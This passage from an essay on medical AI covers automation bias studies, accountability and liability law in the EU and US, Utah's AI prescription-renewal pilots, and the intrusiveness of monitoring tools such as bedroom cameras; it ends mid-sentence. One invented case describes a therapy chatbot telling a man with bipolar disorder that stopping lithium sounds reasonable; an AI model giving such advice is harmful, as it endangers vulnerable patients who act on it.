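A system can also withhold the predictions it is least sure about. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a version of this with vignettes about the same three causes of respiratory failure that Jabbour and colleagues used. The software hid potentially harmful predictions and told clinicians it had done so. This reduced the damage from wrong advice overall, but clinicians more often failed to give treatment that patients needed, possibly because they took the missing prediction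 as a sign that nothing was wrong. The researchers assumed that the software could already identify the harmful predictions. A hospital would first have to solve that problem, which is much of what explanations are supposed to help with.

### From a vignette to a ward

Errors were far more common in these experiments than they would be in a good product. Nearly a third of the suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment were wrong, and half of the AI predictions in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment came from the biased model. Researchers need many errors to measure how people respond to them, but participants who see many errors may become suspicious. Staff on a ward where a tool is nearly always right may stop checking it, so an experiment could underestimate how often they would miss a rare error.

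The patients in an experiment can be unusual too. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer. In a Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, standard reading found cancer in about five of every 1,000 women. Readers may respond differently to an AI's mark if they expect cancer in half of cases rather than one in 200.

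In practice, clinicians can also examine the patient, repeat a test or ask a colleague, which a vignette doesn't allow. Any of these checks might expose an error that nobody could detect on a screen. The set-up in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* was more realistic than a vignette. Physicians examined a mannequin and reviewed patient data before an experimenter playing a nurse asked what fluids and drugs to give. They still had only six staged patients to assess, without the interruptions and competing demands of a normal shift.

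Staff at work can ignore AI advice, as the Copenhagen emergency dispatchers largely seem to have done, but participants in an experiment have to look at it. A vignette study that finds too much trust in AI may therefore have little relevance to a ward where the main problem is too little trust.

Most of these experiments also end before habits can form. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided examinations before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% of unaided examinations afterwards. If routine use caused this decline, clinicians could become worse at catching a tool's errors the longer they work with it. But this was a single before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the clinics could explain the drop.

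AI advice can still improve care overall. In the Swedish screening trial, which had nearly 106,000 participants, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Some of the radiologists with AI support may well have followed wrong advice, but the gains outweighed the losses on this measure. The trial did not test whether explanations contributed.

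For some treatments, the errors that staff catch would be hard to count even in a study on a real ward. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* notes that most medical research on explanations has used diagnoses with an agreed correct answer. Managing blood pressure and fluids in sepsis has no such answer, and competent doctors may choose different doses for the same patient. If a doctor rejects the system's dose and the patient recovers, the hospital does not know whether the rejected dose was wrong.

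## Accountability for a harmful output

Clinicians will miss some wrong outputs, with or without explanations. When one of those outputs harms a patient, someone should have to answer for it. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's terms for the two sides of accountability. The "actor" has to give the account, and the "forum" questions and judges it. A claim that someone is accountable is incomplete unless it specifies to whom, for what and with what possible consequences. A surgeon who operates while drunk, for instance, answers to a licensing board and may lose the right to practise.

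Bagave and colleagues distinguish the forum from the people who handed over power. In health care those people are patients, who rely on experts but usually cannot discipline them, so courts, regulators, licensing boards and hospital committees have to do it.

Being accountable is different from causing harm, deserving blame or being liable. Suppose a nurse injects a drug that the manufacturer mislabelled, and it injures the patient. The nurse caused the injury but deserves no blame if the label looked normal. A hospital committee may still ask the nurse to explain what happened. The manufacturer may be liable for compensation even if it took reasonable care. The hospital's chief pharmacist may have to explain how the hospital checks its medicines, despite having been at home at the time.

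### Control and knowledge

Bagave and colleagues adopt two conditions that Habli and colleagues applied to medical AI: to be fairly held responsible, someone must have had enough control over what happened and enough knowledge of it.

A black box mainly limits what its user knows. A physician who sees a sepsis score of 80 may know how often such scores are right, but not why this patient received one. The physician still has control, because they don't have to follow the alert.

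A closed-loop system mainly weakens control. A doctor who sets a pump's glucose target cannot stop a dose the pump gives months later. The company's engineers still know how today's pumps calculate a dose, even if nobody at the bedside does. A closed-loop pump that ran on a black box would weaken both control and understanding.

Control can also be weak when a tool only gives advice. Bagave and colleagues point out that using advice well takes training, thought and time, and a physician with 30 seconds to respond has little time to think. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even the most experienced radiologists chose the correct grade less than half the time when the suggested grade was wrong. It would be harsh to call a radiologist careless for a mistake that most of their peers also made.

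### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. The designers did not write the rule that produced the harmful output and could not have predicted it. The operator could not control the machine closely enough to prevent it. Blaming or punishing the machine would be pointless. If nobody else is responsible, a patient can suffer serious harm with nobody to blame.

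The argument is weaker when earlier decisions are considered. People chose the training data, bought the tool, and decided how closely staff would check it. They controlled these choices, and although they may not have foreseen the particular error, they could foresee that there would be errors. If the researchers in the pneumonia project had used the neural network they distrusted and a patient had died, they could hardly have said they had no warning.

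Organisations can also assign duties before anything goes wrong. A company can agree to investigate every injury and pay for those its product causes, whether or not anyone deserves blame. This closes the gap in accountability and liability, though it may leave some harms for which nobody is to blame. Such harms already occur in medicine, where a patient can die of a rare drug reaction even though everyone acted well. The family can still receive an honest explanation and, in some systems, compensation.

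Gaps in accountability are most likely to appear when several organisations each do part of the work. Bagave and colleagues describe hospitals, data suppliers and AI companies that answer to separate authorities, with no body overseeing the whole system and no clear process for passing information between them. Each can then blame another. This is an organisational failure, and people can fix it without making the model easier to understand.

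### When the nearest clinician takes the blame

The opposite worry is that the wrong person will take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the human closest to it can absorb the blame, even if that person had little control over it, which protects the technology and its makers.

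Bagave and colleagues note that clinicians often bear the accountability for a final decision because they choose whether to act on the AI's advice. The FDA's exemption for decision support also assumes that a professional can review the recommendation. After an injury, an investigator can easily identify the doctor who clicked "accept", but finding out who set the alert threshold two years earlier, or why one nurse had to watch 60 patients, takes much more work.

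Misplaced blame and a responsibility gap can occur together. If a hospital disciplines a doctor and closes the case, nobody may question the vendor that overstated the tool's accuracy. But clinicians should still answer for missing an error if a competent colleague with the same training, information and time would probably have caught it.

### Sharing accountability

Bagave and colleagues propose three tiers of joint accountability. At the product level, separate parties are accountable for the data, the model and the treatment plan. At the process level, they use audits and records of their choices to account for how they built and deployed them. At the decision level, the AI team and the health professionals share accountability for the patient's outcome, because both influenced it.

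They expect sharing accountability to reduce scapegoating and improve communication. That is plausible, but they drew the framework from a reading of the literature and acknowledge that it has no empirical grounding yet. Sharing accountability could also make matters worse, since each party can blame the others.

Joint and several liability is a partial legal remedy. An injured person can claim full compensation from any one of the responsible parties, who then settle their shares among themselves. A hospital could do something similar by naming one person who must answer the patient's questions and can demand records from everyone else.

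### Does accountability need explainability?

An accountable doctor has to justify the decision to treat, as Sendak and colleagues concluded about Sepsis Watch, and can do so even after following a black-box model. The doctor might say that the alert was right for about one flagged patient in five at that hospital, that the patient's blood pressure was falling, and that waiting was riskier than giving antibiotics. A committee could judge that account without knowing anything about the model's weights.

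*Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) draws on ethnographic studies of breast cancer screening and of team meetings that plan cancer treatment. Staff in these settings made themselves accountable to one another and to their organisation, not just to a single user or patient. An AI system's explanation of its output therefore becomes material for the account that a professional has to give.

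Accounts can be formal, such as minutes and written explanations, or situated, meaning that a speaker fits them to the listener and can rephrase them if the listener is confused. A heat map is closer to a formal account. If a surgeon at a meeting doesn't see why the coloured area matters, the radiologist has to explain it, and may not know the reason.

An unfaithful explanation can even damage accountability. Bagave and colleagues mention research that checks explanations against expert opinion, on the theory that clinicians will more readily justify their decisions with explanations that match it. If a matching explanation is unfaithful, a doctor who repeats it to a committee would be giving a false reason in good faith.

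Bagave and colleagues conclude that explainability is one tool for accountability and not a solution by itself. Other tools answer different questions.

| Tool | What it can help establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Why the model may have produced the output | Whether the explanation is faithful, and whether anyone should have acted differently |
| Log | What data arrived, what the system did, and when | Why the model treated the data as it did |
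| Validation record | What the vendor and hospital knew about errors beforehand | What went wrong for this patient |
| Incident review | How software, staffing and workload combined to cause harm | Who should pay |
| Insurance | Whether money is available for compensation | Whether anyone will correct the fault |
| Developer liability | Whether the company must pay | What happened, if neither side can prove it |

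For most harmful outputs, the log and the validation record are more useful than an explanation. Investigators can use the log to reconstruct an insulin dose that nobody saw, and the validation record to tell whether the hospital took a known risk or the vendor hid one.

Records can be hard to interpret without inside knowledge. Procter and colleagues recount a 1950s study of a Californian psychiatric clinic in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel found that most files lacked seemingly important information. Staff could still make sense of them because they knew the people and procedures involved. A software log can have the same weakness if only the company's engineers can interpret it.

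Explainability matters most when investigators want to know whether an error will happen again. A log might show that a pump gave 12 units after a particular series of readings. Engineers then have to find out which other readings would produce the same mistake, which is much easier with an interpretable model.

### The law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. In healthcare, that category covers medical device software that an outside body must assess before sale, along with certain listed uses, such as triage of emergency patients. Bagave and colleagues apply the label more broadly, to healthcare AI in general.

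Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging. Article 13 requires enough transparency for a hospital to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, including by overriding or stopping it and staying aware of automation bias. Neither article requires an interpretable model.

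Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in some decisions that significantly affect them. The right covers most of the listed high-risk uses, but no other systems. A patient could invoke it for an emergency triage system, but generally not for a sepsis alert that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

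Compensation falls under a separate law, the revised Product Liability Directive. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The previous rules still apply to older products. Member states keep some choice over whether a company can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered when it sold the product.

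The new directive explicitly treats software as a product. A manufacturer that was not careless is still liable for injury caused by a defect, and injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. Companies are jointly and severally liable when more than one is responsible for the same damage.

The directive also helps patients when it is difficult to prove what went wrong inside a black box. Once a patient has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely, though the company can try to disprove it. Companies may still sell opaque products, but they bear more of the risk when nobody can explain an injury.

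National law still governs most claims against doctors and hospitals for careless treatment. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

### The law in the United States

American patients bring most such claims under state law. To win a malpractice case, a patient generally has to show that a clinician's care fell below the professional standard and that this caused an injury. The court asks what a reasonable clinician would have done in the circumstances, so following or ignoring an AI tool does not by itself decide whether the clinician was negligent.

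A product liability claim usually alleges a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In many states, a patient who alleges an unsafe design must show that a reasonable, safer alternative existed. If Rudin is right that interpretable models often match black boxes, a patient's lawyers might propose one as the alternative. They would still have to show that it would have prevented the injury.

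In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law bars many state-law claims over devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Devices that reach the market because they resemble an existing product generally do not have this protection. Two patients with similar injuries could therefore have very different chances of compensation, depending on how the FDA reviewed their devices.

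### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing how to assign these duties when an AI system renews prescriptions. State law allows Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to waive specific rules for a company while it collects evidence on safety. The Utah Department of Commerce announced a pilot with the company Doctronic in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Patients prove their identity, photograph their medicine and answer questions about side effects, other drugs and changes in their health. The AI can recommend a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, but cannot start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

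The pilot has three phases. In the first, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, the AI issues renewals itself and a doctor reviews every one afterwards. In the third, doctors review a monthly sample of 5% to 10% of renewals. The AI would become an intervention in the second phase, because it would renew a treatment before any clinician had decided to.

#### Who bears liability

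The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for operating and monitoring the service. Doctronic must also protect the two state agencies involved from claims arising from its work. Patients keep every legal remedy they would otherwise have.

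The state also agreed not to discipline a clinician whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. This makes misplaced blame less likely, but it does not stop a patient from suing that clinician.

Doctronic has a malpractice policy that covers the AI, according to Fortune (2026), and IT Brief UK quotes its co-founder Adam Oskowitz as saying "we will take the risk" when patients have problems. These may help a patient recover money, but they do not settle who is legally liable. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, health law professor Michelle Mello says courts have not worked out whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, mostly because nobody has brought them the question.

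The position under federal law is also unsettled. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

Doctronic must log every decision point and send the state monthly reports, which include complaints and how often doctors agree with the AI. But the agreement exempts the AI from a telehealth rule on keeping medical records and making them available to patients. An injured patient may therefore have more trouble than the state in obtaining the evidence.

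The original drug list included apixaban, which prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. Suppose the AI renews it for a patient who has described signs of internal bleeding. In the first phase, the doctor who approved the renewal would have to answer for any harm alongside the company. In the third phase, there is a good chance no doctor would have seen the renewal, so the company should answer for the harm.

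#### Where the pilot stands

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter complaining that they had learned of the agreement only after the state made it. They asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. State officials refused the next day, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

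Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If the AI had acted alone, six or seven of every 100 requests would have led to a renewal that a doctor disagreed with. The sample was small and Doctronic's own doctors supplied the data, though the state has started an independent review.

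A disagreement is not necessarily a dangerous mistake. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from earlier in the pilot, lists no reported serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements it analysed as at most a "minor-to-moderate risk".

A doctor still had to approve every prescription renewal in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The initial 12-month term ran until late that month, and the agreement allows one extension of up to a year. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Utah kept the programme after the board's protest but dropped two drugs.

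Utah approved three more health care pilots in October, this time with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), none of the new agreements shields a company or its clinicians from liability or changes the professional standard of care.

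One of the companies, Nolla Health, uses AI to write first-time prescriptions for acne treatments. Its AI must agree with reviewing doctors at least 95% of the time before the company can move to a phase with less review, and must catch every case in which a patient should not have the drug. HealthDay reports that each prescription carries a clinician's name even though no person writes it. In the last phase, doctors may check only one prescription in ten, so the named clinician could face questions about a prescription they never saw.

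### One harmful event for each tool

The four events below are invented. Who would have to pay depends on the country and the facts, but in each case we can identify who should answer first.

#### A missed case of sepsis

A patient with sepsis scores 20 on a ward where the alert threshold is 25. No alert appears, the physician attributes the fever to a minor infection, and antibiotics start six hours late. The patient survives with permanent kidney damage.

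The hospital should be held accountable first because it chose the threshold. If its model performed like the one Tuttle and colleagues studied, the hospital should have known that about four in ten sepsis cases would go unflagged. It has to show that it told staff this and gave them time to look for sepsis themselves. The physician is accountable if the signs in the chart should have prompted treatment even without an alert. The vendor is accountable if it overstated the model's sensitivity, but a miss within its disclosed error rate would be weak evidence of a defect.

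#### A false warning of relapse

An app flags a patient with schizophrenia because she has stopped leaving home and is awake at night. Her psychiatrist raises her medication dose without calling her. She has a newborn, which explains both changes, and the higher dose makes her so drowsy that she falls and breaks her hip.

The psychiatrist should answer to the patient and, if the patient complains, to the licensing board. The psychiatrist had days to make a phone call that would have exposed the error, and so had real control even if the model was a black box. The clinic would share the responsibility if it had given the psychiatrist 200 flags a week and no time to check them. The developer should explain how often such flags are wrong and whether it warned clinics not to change treatment because of a flag alone.

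#### An overdose during the night

A faulty glucose sensor reads far too high while its wearer sleeps. The closed-loop pump responds with repeated doses of insulin, and the wearer has a seizure. The doctor who set the glucose target months earlier has no chance to intervene.

The manufacturers should answer to both the regulator and the wearer. The sensor's maker has to explain the false readings, and the pump's maker has to explain why its dose limit and alarms did not prevent the overdose. The log is the best evidence for dividing responsibility between them because it contains the readings the pump received and the doses it gave.

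Under the EU's new directive, the wearer could claim the full amount from either company if both products were defective. In the United States, a device's premarket approval might block a claim against its maker. The maker would still have to answer to the FDA, so it could be accountable for the injury without being liable to the wearer.

#### Advice to stop a medicine

A man with bipolar disorder tells a therapy chatbot that lithium makes him feel numb. The chatbot replies that stopping the drug sounds like a reasonable way to take back control. He stops taking it, becomes manic and spends a month in hospital.

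The company that offers the chatbot should be held accountable, because it chose to let it reply to people in crisis without human review. The company may object that the man made his own decision, or that it sold the product only for general wellbeing. The first objection is weak if the company knew that people with serious mental illness were using the chatbot. The second may affect which regulator has authority, but it does not explain why the chatbot discussed lithium.

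If the man's own therapist had offered him the chatbot, the therapist would be accountable for recommending it and for responding to any warning it sent. It would be unfair to blame the therapist for failing to stop a reply the chatbot sent while they were asleep.

It is uncertain whether an American court would order the company to pay. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the company behind Character.AI, a general-purpose chatbot app, after a teenager's suicide. The parties later agreed to settle, so there was no verdict on whether the app was defective.

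## Intrusiveness in observation, interruption and action

Before switching on a tool, a hospital has to decide how far the tool may intrude on a patient's life. Although a court can award compensation for an injury, nobody can undo months of unwanted monitoring.

Intrusiveness takes three forms. A tool observes a person when it collects information about them, as a relapse-sensing app does when it logs where its user spent the night. It interrupts a patient or clinician when it demands their attention, for example with a glucose alarm at 3 a.m. or a pop-up during an appointment. It acts on a person when it changes their body, mind or liberty, as an insulin pump does with every dose.

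A single intrusiveness score would hide trade-offs between observation, interruption and action. A closed-loop insulin pump acts on its wearer more than a manual pump does, but it interrupts less because the wearer no longer has to work out every correction. Many people gladly accept this trade-off. A tool can be very intrusive and still be justified, especially if the patient chose it.

### Invasiveness, privacy and inconvenience

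Physical invasiveness means entering the body, so a blood test that takes a minute is physically invasive, while a bedroom camera is not, even if it runs all night.

Observation can cause a loss of privacy, but intrusiveness and loss of privacy are different. An alarm that wakes a patient is intrusive even though it reveals nothing about them, and a hospital that leaks ten-year-old records causes a loss of privacy without observing anyone again.

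Inconvenience depends on the time and effort a tool requires, so a tool can be intrusive without being inconvenient. A microphone that runs unnoticed in a pocket requires no effort, but it is far more intrusive than a watch that needs charging every evening.

Research on home telehealth, which lets clinicians monitor people at home, uses the related idea of obtrusiveness. *Defining Obtrusiveness in Home Telehealth Technologies* (Hensel, Demiris and Courtney, 2006) defines it as a user's overall judgment that a technology has undesirable features or effects that stand out physically or psychologically. The paper proposes 22 categories of obtrusiveness, grouped into eight dimensions. *Telecare, obtrusiveness, acceptance and use*, which applied the framework to telecare users in England, lists embarrassment, interference with daily activities and a sense of lost independence among the categories.

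The framework captures burdens that an engineer might overlook. An emergency pendant collects almost no data, but its owner may hate that it makes them look frail. However, the framework defines obtrusiveness by what the user perceives, so a hidden camera would not count as obtrusive until the user found it. The framework also lists affordability, but a high price is not an intrusion, even though it is a good reason to refuse a device.

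### The intervention ladder and the least restrictive alternative

In 2007 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, published an "intervention ladder" for public health policy. The lowest rung is doing nothing or monitoring the situation. The next rungs are providing information, enabling choice, changing the default, offering incentives, imposing disincentives and restricting choice, and the top rung is eliminating choice. A government needs a stronger justification for each higher rung.

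The ladder ranks measures by how much choice they leave people, which works well for tools that act on people but badly for tools that observe them. The Council had governments in mind, and monitoring by a government can mean counting cases of a disease across a population. A camera that films a patient all night on a psychiatric ward would be on the same rung. The ladder also barely distinguishes between degrees of interruption, since a quiet icon and a pop-up that blocks the screen both count as providing information.

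Under psychiatry's principle of the least restrictive alternative, staff should choose the option that restricts a patient least while still meeting the need for care or safety. In *Lake v. Cameron* (1966), a federal appeals court in Washington ordered a search for alternatives to confinement for a 60-year-old woman whom a hospital was holding because she wandered and got lost. The court suggested that she might carry an identity card so that the police could take her home. In 1991 the United Nations General Assembly adopted principles that entitle psychiatric patients to the "least restrictive or intrusive treatment" appropriate to their health needs and other people's safety.

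To apply the principle, staff have to compare the available options. A camera may restrict a patient less than a nurse who sits by the bed all night, but more than an occasional knock on the door. The comparison is harder when the options intrude in different ways, because the principle includes no method for deciding whether being woken four times is worse than being filmed.

### An implant that nobody notices

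Some people with epilepsy have an implant that records the brain's electrical activity and sends a short pulse when it detects a pattern linked to seizures. The wearer usually cannot feel the pulses. After the operation, the implant may cause no inconvenience and be barely obtrusive. It is still highly intrusive, because it observes the brain continuously and acts on it without the wearer approving each pulse.

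An implanted heart monitor and an implant that changes what an organ does are both physically invasive, and both might require a cut in the skin. But the monitor only records the heart's rhythm, and a patient deciding between treatments would want to know about this difference.

The brain implant also shows that calling a device intrusive is not in itself a criticism. A person who chose the implant to prevent seizures may consider it the best part of their medical care. Their consent helps justify the intrusion but does not reduce it, and they still have an interest in knowing what the device records and who can change its settings.

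### A phone that touches nobody and records everything

A relapse-sensing app does not touch its user and may never interrupt them, but it can record their movement, location and sleep for a year.

*Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Health Care* (Kostick-Quenet, 2026) reports interviews with 102 people about passive sensing, which collects data continuously without the patient having to do anything. The interviews took place between January and August 2023 and lasted about 45 minutes each. The researchers counted how many people in each group raised each concern at least once. Privacy was the most common concern, at 86%, followed by the trustworthiness of the technology, at 71%, and harm to patients, at 64%.

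| Group | Raised data privacy | Raised harm to patients |
|---|---|---|
| Adolescent patients | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Caregivers | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Clinicians | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Developers | 16 of 21 | 9 of 21 |
| Ethics, law and policy scholars | 19 of 21 | 18 of 21 |

The counts record what people brought up, not how much it mattered to them. The adolescents and caregivers came from a study that was testing this kind of tool, so families who disliked the idea may not have taken part. Nine of the adolescents had no diagnosis or symptoms, and the diagnoses in the group did not include psychosis.

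Participants' comments are more informative than the percentages. Many patients and caregivers were comfortable with clinicians using the data for care but worried about what else might happen to it. Some participants called real-time tracking "creepy", and some feared that patients would agree to it because they thought they might lose treatment if they refused. Participants also warned that people who feel watched rather than supported may withhold information, and that someone with psychosis may experience tracking as surveillance. Observation can therefore harm a patient even if no data leaks and no one acts on a flag.

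### Cameras in psychiatric bedrooms

Oxevision monitors patients in psychiatric bedrooms through an infrared camera. Its British maker, formerly Oxehealth, renamed both itself and the product LIO in 2025. *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts* (Williamson, 2026) estimates that about 40% of NHS mental health trusts use it, while LBC's *Use of controversial cameras to monitor mental health patients* puts the estimate at half.

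Channel 4 News' *Why cameras in mental health bedrooms are under scrutiny* describes a demonstration in which a screen showed patients' beds in green, yellow or red depending on the alert. Staff could select a patient and see a 15-second video while the system measured pulse and breathing. Although staff see only short clips, the camera runs day and night. When the first objections reached the press, Oppenheim's *NHS trusts ‘must stop’ filming mental health patients in bedrooms 24/7* reported that the system stored its recordings for 24 to 72 hours.

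The usual alternative, checking on patients in person, is also intrusive. In Britain's high-secure hospitals, staff typically look through a window in the bedroom door every 15 to 30 minutes, according to *A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology for patients*. They can miss incidents between checks, and measuring vital signs in person can cause insomnia, which research has linked to agitation and suicidal behaviour. A camera replaces some of these interruptions with more observation, and which is less intrusive may depend on the patient.

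#### Evidence on safety

The main evidence that the cameras prevent self-harm comes from a single study. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), England's health and social care regulator, commissioned a review of 68 documents and 11 interviews. *Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* (2025) reports that, in the single study, self-harm in bedrooms fell by 44% on wards with cameras and bedroom incidents involving ligatures fell by 48%, in relative terms. One trust also reported a 26% fall in the use of restraint on four intensive care wards.

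These figures are weak grounds for putting a camera in every bedroom. *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*, a systematic review, found seven studies of Oxevision and rated them all low quality. All seven had declared conflicts of interest. Only one measured self-harm, comparing two wards with the system to two without. On the wards with the system, ligature incidents fell significantly after staff introduced it, but self-harm did not. Part of the reduction relative to the comparison wards may therefore reflect changes on those comparison wards.

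Neither side's totals show whether the cameras make patients safer. The company cites 1,774 incidents in which the system helped staff respond to a patient who could have come to serious harm, but nobody knows how many of those patients staff would have reached without it. Lawyers for bereaved families point to deaths. According to UA.News' *Families call for ban on cameras in England's psychiatric wards*, a public inquiry heard that, over two years, five patients at one Essex trust died by suicide or unexpectedly while under Oxevision monitoring. Without a comparison group, that number cannot show whether the cameras made deaths more or less likely.

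One of those deaths does show how monitoring can fail. Elise Sebastian, 16, died in 2021 on a ward where staff had not checked on her adequately and had muted her Oxevision monitor. The camera intruded on her privacy, but she did not get the help that was supposed to justify it.

#### Patients' objections

A woman whom Channel 4 News calls Loretta worked in the NHS and had raised concerns about Oxevision before becoming a patient. She says staff used it in her care after she refused consent. To get away from the camera, she dragged her mattress into the bathroom and slept in the shower, which came on every couple of hours.

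Fear of being watched is a symptom for some patients. The mother of Sophie Alderman, a 27-year-old who died in an Essex hospital in 2022, told the inquiry that the camera had contributed to her daughter's paranoia. *A response to “Surveillance is not safety”* (Dewa, Hafferty and colleagues, 2026), a reply to critics, acknowledges that patients in a study at a high-secure hospital also described paranoia and anxiety. A women's unit in London dropped its pilot after patients and staff complained that constant filming was harming survivors of sexual violence.

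These accounts are strong evidence that some patients suffer such distress severely, though they cannot show how common it is. They also undermine the idea that a device is harmless because it is contactless. The company's head of patient safety has accepted that the system may not suit everyone. The National Survivor User Network (NSUN) reports that in October 2025 the company also acknowledged that round-the-clock recording in bedrooms could be "a significant invasion of privacy".

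England's health ombudsman has since partly upheld a complaint from a patient known as Miss B. It found that the Essex NHS trust's use of Oxevision had worsened her anxiety and undermined her trust, and told the NHS trust to pay her £925, according to *NHS trust criticised for remote patient monitoring*.

#### Current guidance

In February 2025, NHS England published *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*, which tells trusts to seek consent from every patient who has the capacity to give it, and to explain how they can withdraw it. If a patient lacks capacity, someone with legal authority can consent, or staff must follow a formal process to decide what is in the patient's best interests. A trust must never apply a technology to everyone on a ward as a "blanket approach", and should not use it to reduce the time staff spend with patients.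 NHS England also cites a systematic review it requested, which found that current evidence does not support using surveillance technology on these wards to improve safety, improve care or cut costs. Trusts that want to buy a product that has little good evidence to support it should first run an independently evaluated trial.

NSUN criticises the principles because they do not oblige trusts to do any of this. But the underlying human rights and data protection laws do bind trusts, and NHS England warns that blanket use could be unlawful.

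In its *Brief guide* (2025), the regulator, CQC, asks providers to obtain consent or carry out a best-interests assessment for most patients. For patients detained under the Mental Health Act, it asks them to follow the Act's code of practice and consider the patient's views. Inspectors could therefore give a detained patient's refusal less weight than NHS England's wording suggests, although detained patients are the least able to avoid the camera by leaving.

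Some designs give the patient more control. IO+'s *Smart camera eases pressure on nursing staff* (2026) describes cameras in a Dutch hospital that monitor people after heart surgery and have a cover that patients can close by pulling a cord. This control would be more of a problem on a psychiatric ward, where a patient could close the cover to hide self-harm.

The dispute was still unresolved in October 2026. Lawyers for bereaved families asked the Lampard Inquiry, which is examining deaths among mental health patients in Essex, to recommend suspending the cameras across England, according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* (2026). The inquiry's chair was considering interim recommendations. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, had opened a separate investigation earlier that year.

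### A pop-up or an icon

A randomised trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee tested the effect of interruption while keeping observation much the same. The hospital's model estimates suicide risk from patient records. VUMC News' *AI tested for alerting clinicians of suicide risk at three VUMC clinics* (2025) describes the trial, which took place in neurology clinics between August 2022 and February 2023.

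When a patient with a predicted risk of at least 2% checked in, the software randomly assigned them to one of two kinds of alert. In the interruptive group, the doctor saw a pop-up and an icon in the patient's chart. In the passive group, the doctor saw only the icon and had to hover over it to read the details.

The trial covered 561 patients and 596 appointments. Physician's Weekly's *Interruptive clinical decision support prompts more suicide risk assessments* (2025) reports that doctors decided to assess suicide risk in 42% of cases with the pop-up and 4% with the icon alone. For every 100 appointments, the pop-up therefore led to about 38 more decisions to assess a patient, but it also interrupted about 58 appointments that ended without a decision to assess.

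The result is good evidence that doctors overlook or ignore quiet alerts. A hospital that chose the icon for being less intrusive would have gained very little from its model. But the trial measured decisions to assess patients and was too small to show whether the assessments prevented suicide attempts. It also had no group without alerts, and it lasted only about six months, so it could not show whether doctors would later start dismissing the pop-ups.

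The low threshold was defensible partly because the pop-up was so unintrusive. If the model's estimates are accurate, 98 of every 100 patients at the 2% threshold will not have the outcome it predicts. It is reasonable to ask all 100 a few questions in private, but it would be indefensible to send them all to a locked ward.

### When most flags are wrong

The same reasoning applies to any tool that screens for a rare event. Suppose a clinic monitors 10,000 patients, 50 of whom will have a mental health crisis in the coming month. Its tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%.

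- Of the 50 patients who will have a crisis, it flags 40 and misses 10.
- Of the other 9,950, it wrongly flags 5%, or about 498.
- It flags about 538 patients in all, and 40 / 538 is about 7%.

A flag raises the estimated chance of a crisis from 0.5% to 7%, which is useful, but about 12 patients receive a false flag for every one who receives a correct flag.

The acceptable response depends on that ratio. If p is the share of flags that are right, acting on every flag does more good than harm on average only if:

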